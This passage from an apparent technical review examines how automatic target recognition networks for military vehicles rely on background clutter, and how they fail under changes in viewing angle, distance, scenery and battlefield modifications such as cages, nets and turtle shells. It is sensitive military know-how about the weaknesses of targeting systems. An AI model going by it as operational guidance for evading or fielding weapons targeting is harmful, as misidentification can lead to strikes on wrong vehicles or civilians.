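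The averages hide big differences between vehicles. The network recognised the ZSU, an air defence unit, 99% of the time from the target alone. It recognised the T-72 tank 97% of the time in complete chips and only 16% of the time when the tank was all that remained. For the BTR-70 personnel carrier, clutter alone was enough in 70% of cases. (The ZIL truck scored 97% on clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that "ZIL" may simply be the network's default answer when the evidence is weak.)

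These numbers may overstate how much the network relies on the background. Radar pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the ground and appear in the image outside the vehicle's outline, so some of the "clutter" may contain information about the target. The network had also never trained on chips with blacked-out areas, so part of the drop to 33% may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the grass.

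### Dividing the credit

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a single number on each region's contribution. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C) one at a time and noting how much the score rises at each step. The Shapley value of the clutter is its average rise over all six possible orders:

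φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Here v is the score when only the listed regions are visible. We can apply this to the accuracies that Belloni and colleagues measured if we assume 10% for a completely hidden chip. The clutter then contributes (23 − 10)/3 + (65 − 34)/6 + (27 − 16)/6 + (98 − 33)/3, or 33 of the 88 points above chance. That is about 38%, compared with 47% for the target and 15% for the shadow.

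Li and colleagues applied the formula to a network's internal score for the correct class instead of its accuracy, and filled the hidden regions with faint noise. For a small radar network called A-ConvNet, the shares were 36% for the clutter, 45% for the target and 20% for the shadow, close to the figures above despite the different network and measure. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest share and also the best test accuracy, at 98.2%. A-ConvNet's clutter share rose early in training, as one would expect if the ground was the easier cue.

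Li and colleagues then looked for the properties of the grass that helped the networks identify the class. One was the signal-to-clutter ratio, 20 log₁₀(average brightness of the target ÷ average brightness of the clutter), in decibels. Each class had its own typical ratio, which was nearly the same in the training and test chips. To check that this mattered, they rescaled the clutter in every chip so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels, whatever the class, which makes the vehicle about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground. The clutter's share of the credit fell, so the ratio was one of the causes. It didn't fall to zero, and the larger networks in particular still used the clutter's texture, the fine arrangement of bright and dark points.

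Nobody ever confirmed Fredkin's guess about brightness for the tank photographs, but thirty years later it proved partly right about a different set of vehicles. The usual precaution, normalising each image's overall brightness, would not have prevented the problem because it does not change the brightness ratio between two parts of an image.

### Training without the vehicle

Shaya masked the training and test chips in the same way, so that the black areas in the test chips would not be unfamiliar to the network. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, a modern design already trained on ordinary photographs, and Shaya repeated every run with three random seeds (different starting points for the random parts of training). There were four kinds of input: the full chip, the chip with a black square over the vehicle, the chip with everything outside that square blacked out, and the outline of the mask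 with no radar image. The last tested whether the vehicle's position in the chip revealed its class. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a collection, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size.

On MSTAR the network scored 99.1% with the full image chip and 73.3% with the central 96 by 96 pixels removed. An MSTAR chip is 128 pixels wide and the vehicles are about 40 pixels across, so the second test left only a frame of ground that began well away from the vehicle. Removing a smaller central square, 64 pixels wide, gave 74.9%, which suggests that the useful information is spread through the grass and not concentrated beside the vehicle.

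Shaya adjusted the brightness of each masked chip using only the pixels that were still visible. With the vehicle masked and the ground rescaled to a standard range, the network could not use the signal-to-clutter ratio, so most of the 73.3% probably comes from texture.

MSTAR is thirty years old. ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection from China's National University of Defense Technology, took nearly two years to build and is the largest public radar collection of vehicles. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, in five kinds of scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Liu and colleagues contrast this range with MSTAR's single type of background. They also shifted the vehicles away from the centre of the image chips.

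Shaya's results also show the background shortcut. On the standard split, which mixes all the scenes, the network scored 90.8% with the full image chip and 63.3% with the vehicle removed. Random guessing would score 2.5%. The mask outline alone gave 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3%.

The way the collection is divided probably explains much of it. The standard split randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing. But the radar recorded each view in four polarisations (orientations of the transmitted and received waves), so each view yields four chips of the same vehicle on the same ground. If the split treats every chip separately, there is about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one of the other three chips from a test chip's view is in the training set. Liu and colleagues also say that they did not move the vehicles often, because of the time and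 cost. A network can therefore do well on this test by recognising particular spots on the ground.

### What happens in a new place

ATRNet-STAR also has an official scene-change test, which is closer to what a network would face in war. Networks train on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and are scored on the city, factory and woodland scenes. The table shows Shaya's results as percentages. The row for the training scenes uses chips held back from training.

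| | Full chip | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Mask only | Blind guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | – | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, all scenes mixed | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Using the full chip, which includes the background, instead of the vehicle alone raises the score by two points in the training scenes but lowers it by eight in the new scenes.

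A little probability theory shows why. Let v be the pixels of the vehicle and b the pixels of the background, and suppose that the two are independent once the class y is known. Then

p(y | v, b) ∝ p(v | y) × p(b | y) × p(y).

In the training collection, each vehicle class appeared on its own ground, so p(b | y), the probability of background b given class y, differed a great deal between classes, and a network that multiplied by it made fewer errors. On a new battlefield, a tank and a truck may stand on the same street. The correct factor is then the same for both and cancels out, but the network still applies something like the old factor because it has not been retrained.

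Suppose the vehicle's pixels favour "tank" over "truck" by 4 to 1, which on its own would give the right answer. If the ground resembles the patch where a truck stood in training, and favours "truck" by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 4 for "truck". Ground unlike any training patch can also cause errors. A city street looks like neither sandstone nor bare soil, but the network's calculation will still favour some of the 40 classes over others, usually wrongly.

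The collapse of the background's value, from 75.6% to 6.9%, also helps with the earlier worry about echoes that spill over from the vehicle. If the black square had merely failed to cover everything the vehicle contributed, some of that contribution should have survived the move to a new scene. Hardly any did. (Buildings and trees could have drowned it out, so this isn't conclusive.)

However, the background accounts for only a small part of the loss. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones with the full chip, and by 64 points with the vehicle alone. Some of that 64-point loss may also come from the background, because Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's bounding box is 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle only" image is ground. But the vehicles themselves also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues describe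 buildings and roadside trees that hide parts of the vehicles, and nearby trees whose echoes overlap them. Removing the background helped least in the woodland, where accuracy rose from 20.0% to 23.9%. This fits the explanation, since a mask around the vehicle can't remove a tree that overlaps it.

Nobody has published a score for radar analysts on the same chips, so it's unclear how much of this is brittleness in the sense of doing worse than a trained person. The eight points are the clearest case, because the network could have gained that accuracy from the same images. An analyst might well fail on some of the rest. The 40 classes also include similar cars from different makers, which are harder to tell apart than a tank and a truck, so these percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for military targets.

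### If the vehicle is enough, why worry?

The 98.5% could be used to defend the MSTAR scores. A network given only the vehicle does almost as well as one given the whole chip, so the vehicle evidently contains enough information for recognition. Heiligers and Huizing got a similar result, 97.2% on the target alone, with masks that followed the vehicle's outline more closely.

This is true, and it is good news for radar as a sensor, but that network had only the vehicle to learn from. A network trained on full chips can also use the grass, and many different mixtures of vehicle and grass give roughly the same training error, so training can arrive at any of them. In the T-72 results it arrived at a bad one, and the network could not recognise the tank without the clutter, although other networks can.

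The 73.3% figure comes from a network trained on background alone, so it shows that the grass contains enough information to identify most vehicles, not that a network trained on full chips uses all of it. Evidence that networks do use the background comes from the credit shares that Li and colleagues calculated for networks trained on full chips, and from the eight points that Shaya's network lost in new scenes because the background was in view.

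A network that can recognize a vehicle without its background in the scenes it was trained on may not be able to in new ones. In ATRNet-STAR, the vehicle alone was enough to classify 94.7% of images correctly in the training scenes but only 30.8% in new scenes.

### Attempts to remove the shortcut

One remedy is to remove the background, either by segmentation, which traces the vehicle's outline, or by cropping the chip tightly around the vehicle. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, object that segmentation is complicated and can lose details of the target, while cropping assumes that the target's size is known in advance. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf add that researchers crop to different sizes and often leave some background in, which makes their results hard to compare. The outline can also reveal the vehicle's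 identity. The standard MSTAR outlines come from three-dimensional computer models of each vehicle, so making them required knowing which vehicle was in the image. In the field, the software would have to draw the outline without knowing that.

A recognition network would also have to find the vehicle first. Shaya's 30.8% relies on boxes that people had drawn, and detectors also do worse when the scene changes. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, DiffDet4SAR scored highest of the detectors in the new scenes, but its mean average precision was 37.2 there, compared with 90.9 on the standard split.

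A second approach keeps the background but makes it useless as a cue. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* describes a method that cuts MSTAR radar images of empty land into 1,159 chips, including fields, trees, roads and car parks, and selects 175 of them. It then puts a random chip behind each vehicle, using separate pools for training and testing. If every class appears on every kind of ground, the ground no longer predicts the class. Shaya reports that in this work accuracy fell to 50–60% when only the test clutter changed, which is another sign that ordinary training depends heavily on the background. Swapping the background is probably the most straightforward remedy, but no branch covers a pasted vehicle and no wall reflects onto it. The method therefore does not address the part of the accuracy loss that comes from changes in the vehicle's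 own appearance.

*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) takes the same idea further. The network processes an original chip and a copy with altered clutter, and training penalises any difference between the internal features the two produce, as well as wrong labels. This directly trains the network to ignore the background, but only the kinds of background in the altered copies, which may not include a ruined street.

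Dong and colleagues propose causal regularisation, which needs neither outlines nor swapped clutter. A second network takes the same chip as input and assigns a weight to each feature the first network extracts. The weights are meant to be high for features of the vehicle and low for features of the ground. Training minimises the ordinary classification error plus a multiple of the error after this re-weighting. On MSTAR's standard test, the method improved four networks by 0.9 to 5.8 points. It also raised accuracy on unfamiliar variants of the T-72 from 90.9% to 94.0%.

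These gains are weak evidence that the networks stopped using the ground. Neither part of the training target identifies which features belong to the background, so weights that favour the grass also reduce the error as long as the grass predicts the class. All the tests were on MSTAR, where the grass remains a useful cue, so a better score could come from using the vehicle more or from using the grass more effectively. Testing the networks on a different scene would distinguish between these explanations.

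A more recent method, SlotSAR, learns to separate the target's features from the clutter's without outlines to train on. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) reports leading results for it on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

The official scene-change results give some support to teaching a network where the vehicle is. Among networks that use ordinary radar images, without the phase information that some radars keep, the best in new scenes was HDANet, which learns to segment the target as a side task. It scored 33.6%, twice ConvNeXt's 16.5%. (Shaya's ConvNeXt got 22.8% with a different training procedure, so differences of a few points between networks mean little here.) On the standard split, ConvNeXt scored 96.0% and HDANet 89.1%. A buyer choosing between them by the standard score would have picked the network that was half as accurate in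 new scenes, though even HDANet misidentified about two-thirds of the vehicles there.

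## How much accuracy is lost when angle or distance changes?

A vehicle can look different to a sensor just because the sensor has moved, even if the vehicle and its surroundings have not changed. The Air Force missile test could not isolate this effect because more than the viewing angle changed. Two public collections give a better idea of the loss in accuracy: ATRNet-STAR for radar angles and a US Army infrared collection for distance. In the radar tests, a 15-degree change in depression angle typically reduced accuracy by about 30 points. The infrared losses look even larger, but a change of scenery caused part of them.

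### What a new angle does to a radar image

On flat ground, a vehicle's radar shadow has length h / tan θ, where h is the vehicle's height and θ is the depression angle. A smaller angle gives a longer shadow, just as a low sun does.

The radar also places each echo by its travel time. A roof is closer to an aircraft overhead than the ground beneath it is, so its echo returns early and the processor draws it too near the radar, by a distance of h × tan θ. Radar engineers call this layover. For a vehicle 2.5 metres tall:

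| Depression angle | Shadow length | Shift of the roof towards the radar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

MSTAR's standard test, which goes from 17 to 15 degrees, lengthens this shadow by only about a metre.

The bright points change as well. A flat plate reflects radar like a mirror, so it returns a strong echo only when it faces the radar almost squarely. At a wavelength of three centimetres, a plate one metre wide must be within about a degree of square. MSTAR includes a test object called SLICY, made of simple geometric shapes, and *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) compares images of it from two directions three degrees apart. Three of its main reflections disappear from one image to the other. Engineers can't make a 45-degree image by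 stretching a 15-degree one, because some of the surfaces that are bright at 45 degrees may have returned almost nothing at 15.

### The cost of an angle gap

ATRNet-STAR contains images at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of these angles that leave at least one out, then tested each network at its missing angles. Every network trained on 230 images of each of the 40 vehicle types, regardless of the number of angles, so differences in accuracy could not come from the number of images. Average accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

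The table shows results for the networks trained at a single angle. The figures on the diagonal, where training and test angles match, come from images held back from training.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

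The size of the gap clearly matters, but so do the angles themselves. Across all the combinations, accuracy at a 15-degree gap ranged from 36.7% to 72.5%, a wider spread than the difference in average accuracy between the smallest and largest gaps. Going from 30 to 45 degrees is fairly easy, but going from 45 to 60 is hard. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the dominant reflectors all change fastest at steep angles, but has not tested this. The geometry above supports this only for layover. The shadow changes most between 15 and 30 degrees, so it is probably not what makes 60 degrees hard.

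Shaya summarises the loss as 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees between the training and test angles. This rate mixes easy and hard test angles, because only the two extreme angles are 45 degrees apart.

Accuracy falls more gradually when the test angle is held fixed. For images taken at 60 degrees, average accuracy is 39% when the training and test angles differ by 15 degrees, 30% when they differ by 30 and 22% when they differ by 45. For images taken at 15 degrees, it is 56%, 46% and 30%. The first 15 degrees of difference cause by far the largest drop, since networks trained at the test angle itself scored 83% and 88%. Those two scores are somewhat inflated, because the held-back images can include near-copies of training images, such as the same view in another polarisation.

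Training on more angles did not help when the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle stayed the same. At a 15-degree gap, networks with one, two and three training angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3% accuracy. Adding a more distant angle could lower accuracy. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, while splitting the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%. An extra angle is valuable if it narrows the gap. For a test at 60 degrees, replacing half of the 15-degree images with 45-degree ones raised accuracy from 22.4% to 38.6%.

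Shaya did not test whether a much larger collection would change this, but Liu and colleagues trained on all 24,361 of the 15-degree images, nearly three times as many, for the official benchmark. Their ConvNeXt, a network of the same family, scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 and 21.3% at 60. That is nine points better than Shaya's result at 30 degrees and no better at 60. The training procedures also differed, so the comparison is rough, but more images from the wrong angle don't seem to close a large gap. No other network in the benchmark beat ConvNeXt at any of these angles. Changing the radar's frequency band lowered accuracy much less, to 88.4% for ConvNeXt.

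### Turned and off-centre vehicles

Accuracy also drops when a vehicle's heading differs from those in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on vehicles with headings between 0 and 60 degrees relative to the radar, and tested them on all the other headings. Accuracy ranged from 15% to 29%. The best network, a vision transformer, scored 44.4% on headings from 300 to 360 degrees but only 34.4% on those from 60 to 120, although both ranges border the training range. This is probably because the left and right sides of most vehicles are nearly mirror images, so a vehicle turned 30 degrees one way resembles a reflection of one turned 30 degrees the other way. Developers can record every heading of a vehicle they can borrow, but they may have only a few views of an enemy's.

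Changes in the vehicle's position within the image are a much easier problem. Furukawa (2017), in *Deep Learning for Target Classification from SAR Imagery*, trained a network on MSTAR chips with the vehicle centred. It scored 98.75% on centred test chips but less than 90% when the vehicle was three pixels off centre. The vehicles were about 40 pixels across, and a detector in the field would often misplace a chip by three pixels. Training on randomly shifted crops kept accuracy at about 98% for a three-pixel shift and raised it to 99.56% on centred chips. ATRNet-STAR already includes random offsets, so networks trained on it must score low at new angles for some other reason.

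*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) reports a far bigger loss from modest offsets and rotations, with 93% accuracy on MSTAR and 41% on images described as ATRNet-STAR. This result deserves little weight because the results table lists T-72s, BMP-2s and other military vehicles from MSTAR, whereas ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian vehicles. Milligan also did not vary offset and rotation separately, so the drop can't be attributed to either one.

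### When the library covers some vehicles and not others

A real training collection is likely to show most vehicles at most angles, with some gaps. Shaya simulated this by training networks at two angles and testing them at the second. Thirty vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle. The other ten had all 230 of their images at the first angle and none at the second. Shaya ran the experiment four times so that each type was missing from the second angle once. The table gives percentages for the missing types, except in the column for covered types.

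| First angle → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the 30 covered types | Missing types' images given a covered type's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 |

At the largest gap, adding 60-degree training images of some vehicle types cut accuracy on the types without them from 22.4% to 9.0%. The network misnamed 91% of the images of those types, and it mistook 89.5% of the images for a type that had 60-degree training images. The latter share would have been about 70% if the network had spread its errors evenly over the other 39 types.

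The calculation that explained the background shortcut also suggests why. Here v is again the vehicle, and a, the general look of images from a given angle, replaces the background. For an image taken at 60 degrees,

p(y | v, a = 60°) ∝ p(v | y, a = 60°) × p(a = 60° | y) × p(y).

Half of each covered type's training images show it at 60 degrees, so p(a = 60° | y) is 0.5 for those types and zero for a missing type. A network that fitted the training data perfectly would never label a 60-degree image as a missing type, however well the vehicle matched. When no type has images at 60 degrees, the angle favours none of them, and the network has to rely on the vehicle. The angle is therefore a shortcut, like the grass in MSTAR. Shaya proposes the same mechanism without testing it directly. The mechanism is consistent with the small effect between 30 and 45 degrees, where the images probably look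 too similar for the angle to be a strong cue.

An overall score would hide the drop in accuracy for some vehicle types. With equal numbers of test images per type, adding 60-degree training images of 30 types raises average accuracy at that angle from 22% to about 54%, but accuracy falls for the ten types without such images. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every angle but may have images of an enemy's newest vehicle from only a few, so accuracy could fall for the vehicle it most wants to recognise.

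Shaya calls these errors "confident misidentifications", but the experiment recorded only the labels, not the confidence scores. A classifier names a type even when its confidence is low, so a wrong label isn't evidence of high confidence. Without the scores, we can't tell whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors.

### What distance does to a camera image

Distance is mainly a problem for cameras. A vehicle in a synthetic aperture radar image covers about the same number of pixels whether the aircraft is near or far. In a camera image it covers fewer pixels as distance increases, because each pixel covers a fixed angle. With the 100-millimetre lens described earlier, that angle is 0.1 milliradian. A vehicle seven metres long, seen from the side at 1 kilometre, spans 7 milliradians, or 70 pixels. At 3 kilometres it spans about 23. Its height shrinks by the same factor, so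 its area in the image falls ninefold. A gun barrel 15 centimetres thick shrinks from one and a half pixels across to half a pixel.

Most tests of how angle and distance affect accuracy use the *ATR Algorithm Development Image Database*, which the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) distributes. It contains mid-wave infrared (3 to 5 micrometres) and visible-light video from the US Army's night-vision directorate. Ten vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, each drove alone around a circle 100 metres across, by day and by night, at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres from the cameras in steps of 500 metres. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) dates the recordings to 2006 and notes that their scenes lack variety.

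*Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields* (Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi, 2023) reports the average size of the vehicles in this video, with front and rear views included. They were 61 pixels wide and 24 high at 1 kilometre, 19 by 8 at 3 kilometres, and 12 by 4 at 5 kilometres, so width and height shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance.

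Small targets are harder for a network to recognize because some detail is lost and the rest appears at a different scale. A filter that learned to respond to a wheel seven pixels wide may not respond when the wheel is only two pixels wide. Kwan and Budavari (2020), in *A high performance approach to detecting small targets*, add that YOLO detectors rely partly on texture, which vehicles this small no longer show.

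### From 99.6 to 37.7

Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, adapted a YOLO detector to small infrared targets and trained it on four of the vehicles at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. Its mean average precision was 99.6 on other frames from those distances but fell to 37.7 at 3 kilometres, where the tank scored 62.2, the sport utility vehicle 39.3 and the pickup truck 16.3. The printed score for the fourth vehicle, an armoured one, is inconsistent with the average, which implies about 33. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank's size and stronger heat signature helped.

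The first figure is inflated because the test frames had near-copies in the training set. The vehicles drove at about 10 miles an hour and the camera took 30 frames a second, so a vehicle moved 15 centimetres and turned by a sixth of a degree from one frame to the next. There would have been near-copies even if the developers kept only one frame in five. The unmodified detector scored 99.4 on the same test, almost the same as the improved one, but only 26.3 at 3 kilometres.

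The second figure doesn't isolate the effect of distance either. Between 2.5 and 3 kilometres the average vehicle becomes only 16% narrower, a smaller change than the random rescaling of up to 30% that Safdar and colleagues applied to their training images. Part of the loss may come from the placement of the boxes, because a box three pixels too low no longer overlaps an eight-pixel-high vehicle enough to count. The background also changed. Poster and colleagues found that the camera's view of the valley is different at 2, 2.5 and 3 kilometres, so the detector had never seen the background in the 3-kilometre test.

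Their own experiment helps separate the two. They trained detectors on eight vehicles at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres, then tested them at those distances and the ones in between. The table compares the mean average precision of YOLOv5s, which Safdar and colleagues started from, with that of a new design by Poster and colleagues.

| Distance | Used in training? | Average vehicle width (pixels) | YOLOv5s | New design |
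| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | yes | 60.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.5 km | no | 39.6 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| 2 km | yes | 30.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2.5 km | no | 22.9 | 44.8 | 67.2 |
| 3 km | yes | 19.2 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 3.5 km | no | 17.0 | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| 4 km | yes | 14.2 | 93.3 | 95.2 |
| 4.5 km | no | 12.6 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| 5 km | yes | 12.2 | 75.7 | 87.4 |

YOLOv5s did much worse at 2.5 kilometres than at 3.5, even though the vehicles are smaller at 3.5 and neither distance was in the training set. Size is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, since scores would then fall steadily with distance. The view at 3.5 kilometres is the same as at 3 and 4, which were in the training set, but the view at 2.5 appears nowhere else.

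At 4.5 kilometres the score is only 19.4, although the vehicles are between the sizes at 4 and 5 kilometres and the view is the same as at 4. The vehicle's position in the valley was new. The high scores at 4 and 5 kilometres therefore probably depend heavily on near-copies of the test frames in the training data, which would make them weak evidence of whether the detector could find a tank elsewhere at the same distance.

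Poster and colleagues also cut out a vehicle that YOLOv5s had detected and pasted copies elsewhere in the same image. The detector missed most of the copies unless they included a 100-pixel-wide square of the original background. Each of its outputs can depend on an area 725 pixels across, which is wider than the whole image. Their new detector limits each output to a much smaller patch, so scenery outside that patch can't affect it. It did better than YOLOv5s at every untrained distance, with the largest gain on the new view at 2.5 kilometres, but took 46 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.5 for YOLOv5s.

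Other remedies deal with size directly. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) rescales every vehicle to the size it would have at 2 kilometres. This returns wheels and turrets to a familiar scale, but it requires knowing the distance, and enlarging a 12-pixel vehicle adds no detail. Kwan and Budavari tried sharpening video with networks that combine neighbouring frames, but concluded that the practical benefit was limited.

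A method that needs no training and looks for small spots that stand out from their surroundings worked better. On four daytime videos of one vehicle at 3.5 to 5 kilometres, it found the vehicle in about 95% of frames, with similar precision. However, it picks the brightest candidate in each frame, which works only when there is exactly one target. It also took over a minute per frame and can't tell a tank from a pickup truck.

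## What happens when vehicles are modified, damaged or new?

Crews modify their vehicles during a war, enemies wreck them, and armies bring in types that nobody photographed beforehand. The best public measurement of how such changes affect recognition comes from TNO, a Dutch defence research organisation. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of uncovered military vehicles. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on other uncovered vehicles but only 56.8 on vehicles under branches, nets or camouflage covers. Older radar tests mostly found smaller losses, but they changed the vehicles much less. Few if any public tests cover tanks fitted with cages or burnt hulls, so claims about those rest mainly on inference.

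### How war changes vehicles

Some Russian tanks had steel screens above their turrets by late 2021, a few months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both armies later welded larger cages onto many kinds of vehicle to stop small drones. In April 2024 a Russian "turtle tank" went into battle near Krasnohorivka, in the Donetsk region, under a sheet-metal shed that hid its turret and most of its hull. That year Ukrainian crews added cages and blocks of Soviet-designed explosive armour to their American Abrams tanks.

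The mix of vehicles changed too. Russian troops drove Chinese-made buggies at the front from late 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 they increasingly attacked on motorcycles and in civilian cars.

The table lists the cue that each change removes or adds. The errors in the last column are inferred from how recognition works, because researchers have measured few of these cases.

| Change | Cue lost or added | Likely error |
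| --- | --- | --- |
| Cage over the turret | Taller silhouette, bars across the turret | Wrong type |
| Turtle shell | Turret, wheels and much of the barrel disappear, and the outline becomes a box | Miss, or a wrong name such as "truck" |
| Added armour blocks | Different turret outline and surface texture | Wrong type |
| Nets and branches | Edges and wheels disappear, heat pattern weakens | Wrong type close up, miss at long range |
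| Missing skirts, fuel drums or wheels | Small details along the sides disappear | Wrong type |
| Burnt hull | Turret and barrel may be gone, no engine heat | Strike on a wreck, if the software still reports a tank |
| Motorcycles and civilian cars | No military cue at all | Miss, or an attack on civilians |
| Types that both armies use | Shape no longer indicates the side | Right name, wrong side |

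These changes can greatly alter a radar image. If a cage adds a metre to a tank's height and its mesh is dense enough to block the pulses, the tank's shadow grows by 3.3 metres at a depression angle of 17 degrees, or about ten pixels in an MSTAR image. Radar doesn't pass through sheet steel, so a turtle shell blocks the turret's echoes and adds new ones from its own flat sides and corners.

The last row of the table is a problem even for a system that recognises every vehicle type correctly, because both sides can use the same types. Russia and Ukraine both inherited T-72 and T-80 tanks and BMP-2 infantry vehicles from the Soviet Union, and each has captured more from the other. Crews paint letters or crosses on their vehicles to show which side they are on. With the 100-millimetre lens described earlier, a painted stripe 20 centimetres wide covers two pixels at 1 kilometre and one at 2 kilometres.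 Mud can hide it altogether.

### Why the name usually fails first

Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, distinguish "classification", which assigns a broad category such as tank or truck, from "identification", which names the specific type of tank. Finding a vehicle is easier than either if it stands out from its surroundings.

A simple calculation shows why small modifications hurt identification most. Suppose a tank has ten independent cues, each of which favours "tank" over "bush" by 3 to 1. Together they favour "tank" by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Suppose also that only two of the ten help to tell a T-72 from a T-80, each by 4 to 1, or 16 to 1 together. If a cage hides those two cues, the odds for "tank" are still about 6,600 to 1, so the detector will still find the vehicle. But the odds between the T-72 and the T-80 are now even, so its choice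 between them will be no better than chance.

Real cues aren't independent, and the order can reverse. A turtle shell hides most of the ten cues at once, and at 3 kilometres a tank under a net may look like any other dark patch in a hedge. In either case, the software may not detect a vehicle to identify.

### What the MSTAR tests measured

MSTAR's extended tests include three kinds of change to a vehicle. Articulation tests turn the turret. Configuration tests change the equipment that crews attach, such as fuel drums. Version tests substitute a variant with the same overall structure but different details.

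Jones and Bhanu ran an early articulation test with a program that was not a neural network. For each vehicle, at every degree of heading, the program stored the distances between pairs of bright points. It then looked up the distances from a new image, and each match counted as a vote for one vehicle at one heading. They stored data for a T-72 and a ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun with their turrets facing forward, then tested the program on the same two vehicles with their turrets turned by 45 degrees. Only 16.5% of the bright points stayed in exactly the same pixel, but 56.5% stayed within one pixel of it, which was enough for the program to identify the vehicle correctly in every image.

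It had only two names to choose from, however. When Jones and Bhanu showed it a BRDM-2, a wheeled patrol car that it had never stored, it called every image a T-72. They then required a minimum number of votes, which cost two images of the ZSU but still left 32 of the 254 BRDM-2 images labelled as T-72s. (How well a score can reject unknown vehicles is a large subject of its own.)

Different equipment was harder for the program to handle than a turned turret. Bhanu and Jones, in *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models* (2001), stored data on one T-72 and one BMP-2 and tested the program on other vehicles of the same two types. It identified 95.2% correctly. Accuracy fell to 92.3% when they added a BTR-70 personnel carrier and the ZSU, for a total of four types, and a real army would need the program to distinguish dozens.

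In one set of tests, neural networks recognized modified vehicles with high accuracy. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) introduced HDANet, the network that later did best in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, and compared it with five others. All six trained on one each of the T-72, BMP-2, BRDM-2 and BTR-70. They scored between 96.0% and 98.5% on five T-72s with different equipment, and between 93.6% and 98.4% on other versions of the T-72 and BMP-2.

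In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) found much larger drops in accuracy. They trained a network on all ten MSTAR classes but included only one of the three T-72s and one of the three BMP-2s, and averaged the results over 100 training runs. The network recognised the T-72 it had trained on 93.4% of the time and the other two T-72s 71.6% of the time. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. Accuracy also depended on which vehicle was used for training. A network trained on the T-72 with serial number S7 recognised number 812 in 84% of images, but one trained on number 132 did so in only 65%.

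Both results include a network trained on T-72 number 132 and tested on S7. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two tests allowed different answers. In the four-class test the T-72 was the only tank, so a network could get it right by recognising tanks in general. Every image in the configuration test was a T-72, so a program that always answered "T-72" would have scored 100%. The ten-class test also included a T-62, an older Soviet tank, and the 2S1, a tracked howitzer with a turret. This explanation isn't certain, because Camus and colleagues used a different network and don't report which wrong names it gave. But it fits the idea that modifying a vehicle makes a network get the exact model wrong before it gets the category wrong.

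The 22-point drop may also overstate the effect of the equipment, because a network that relied on the grass around one T-72 could lose that cue too when tested on a different tank. Camus and colleagues didn't separate the two causes.

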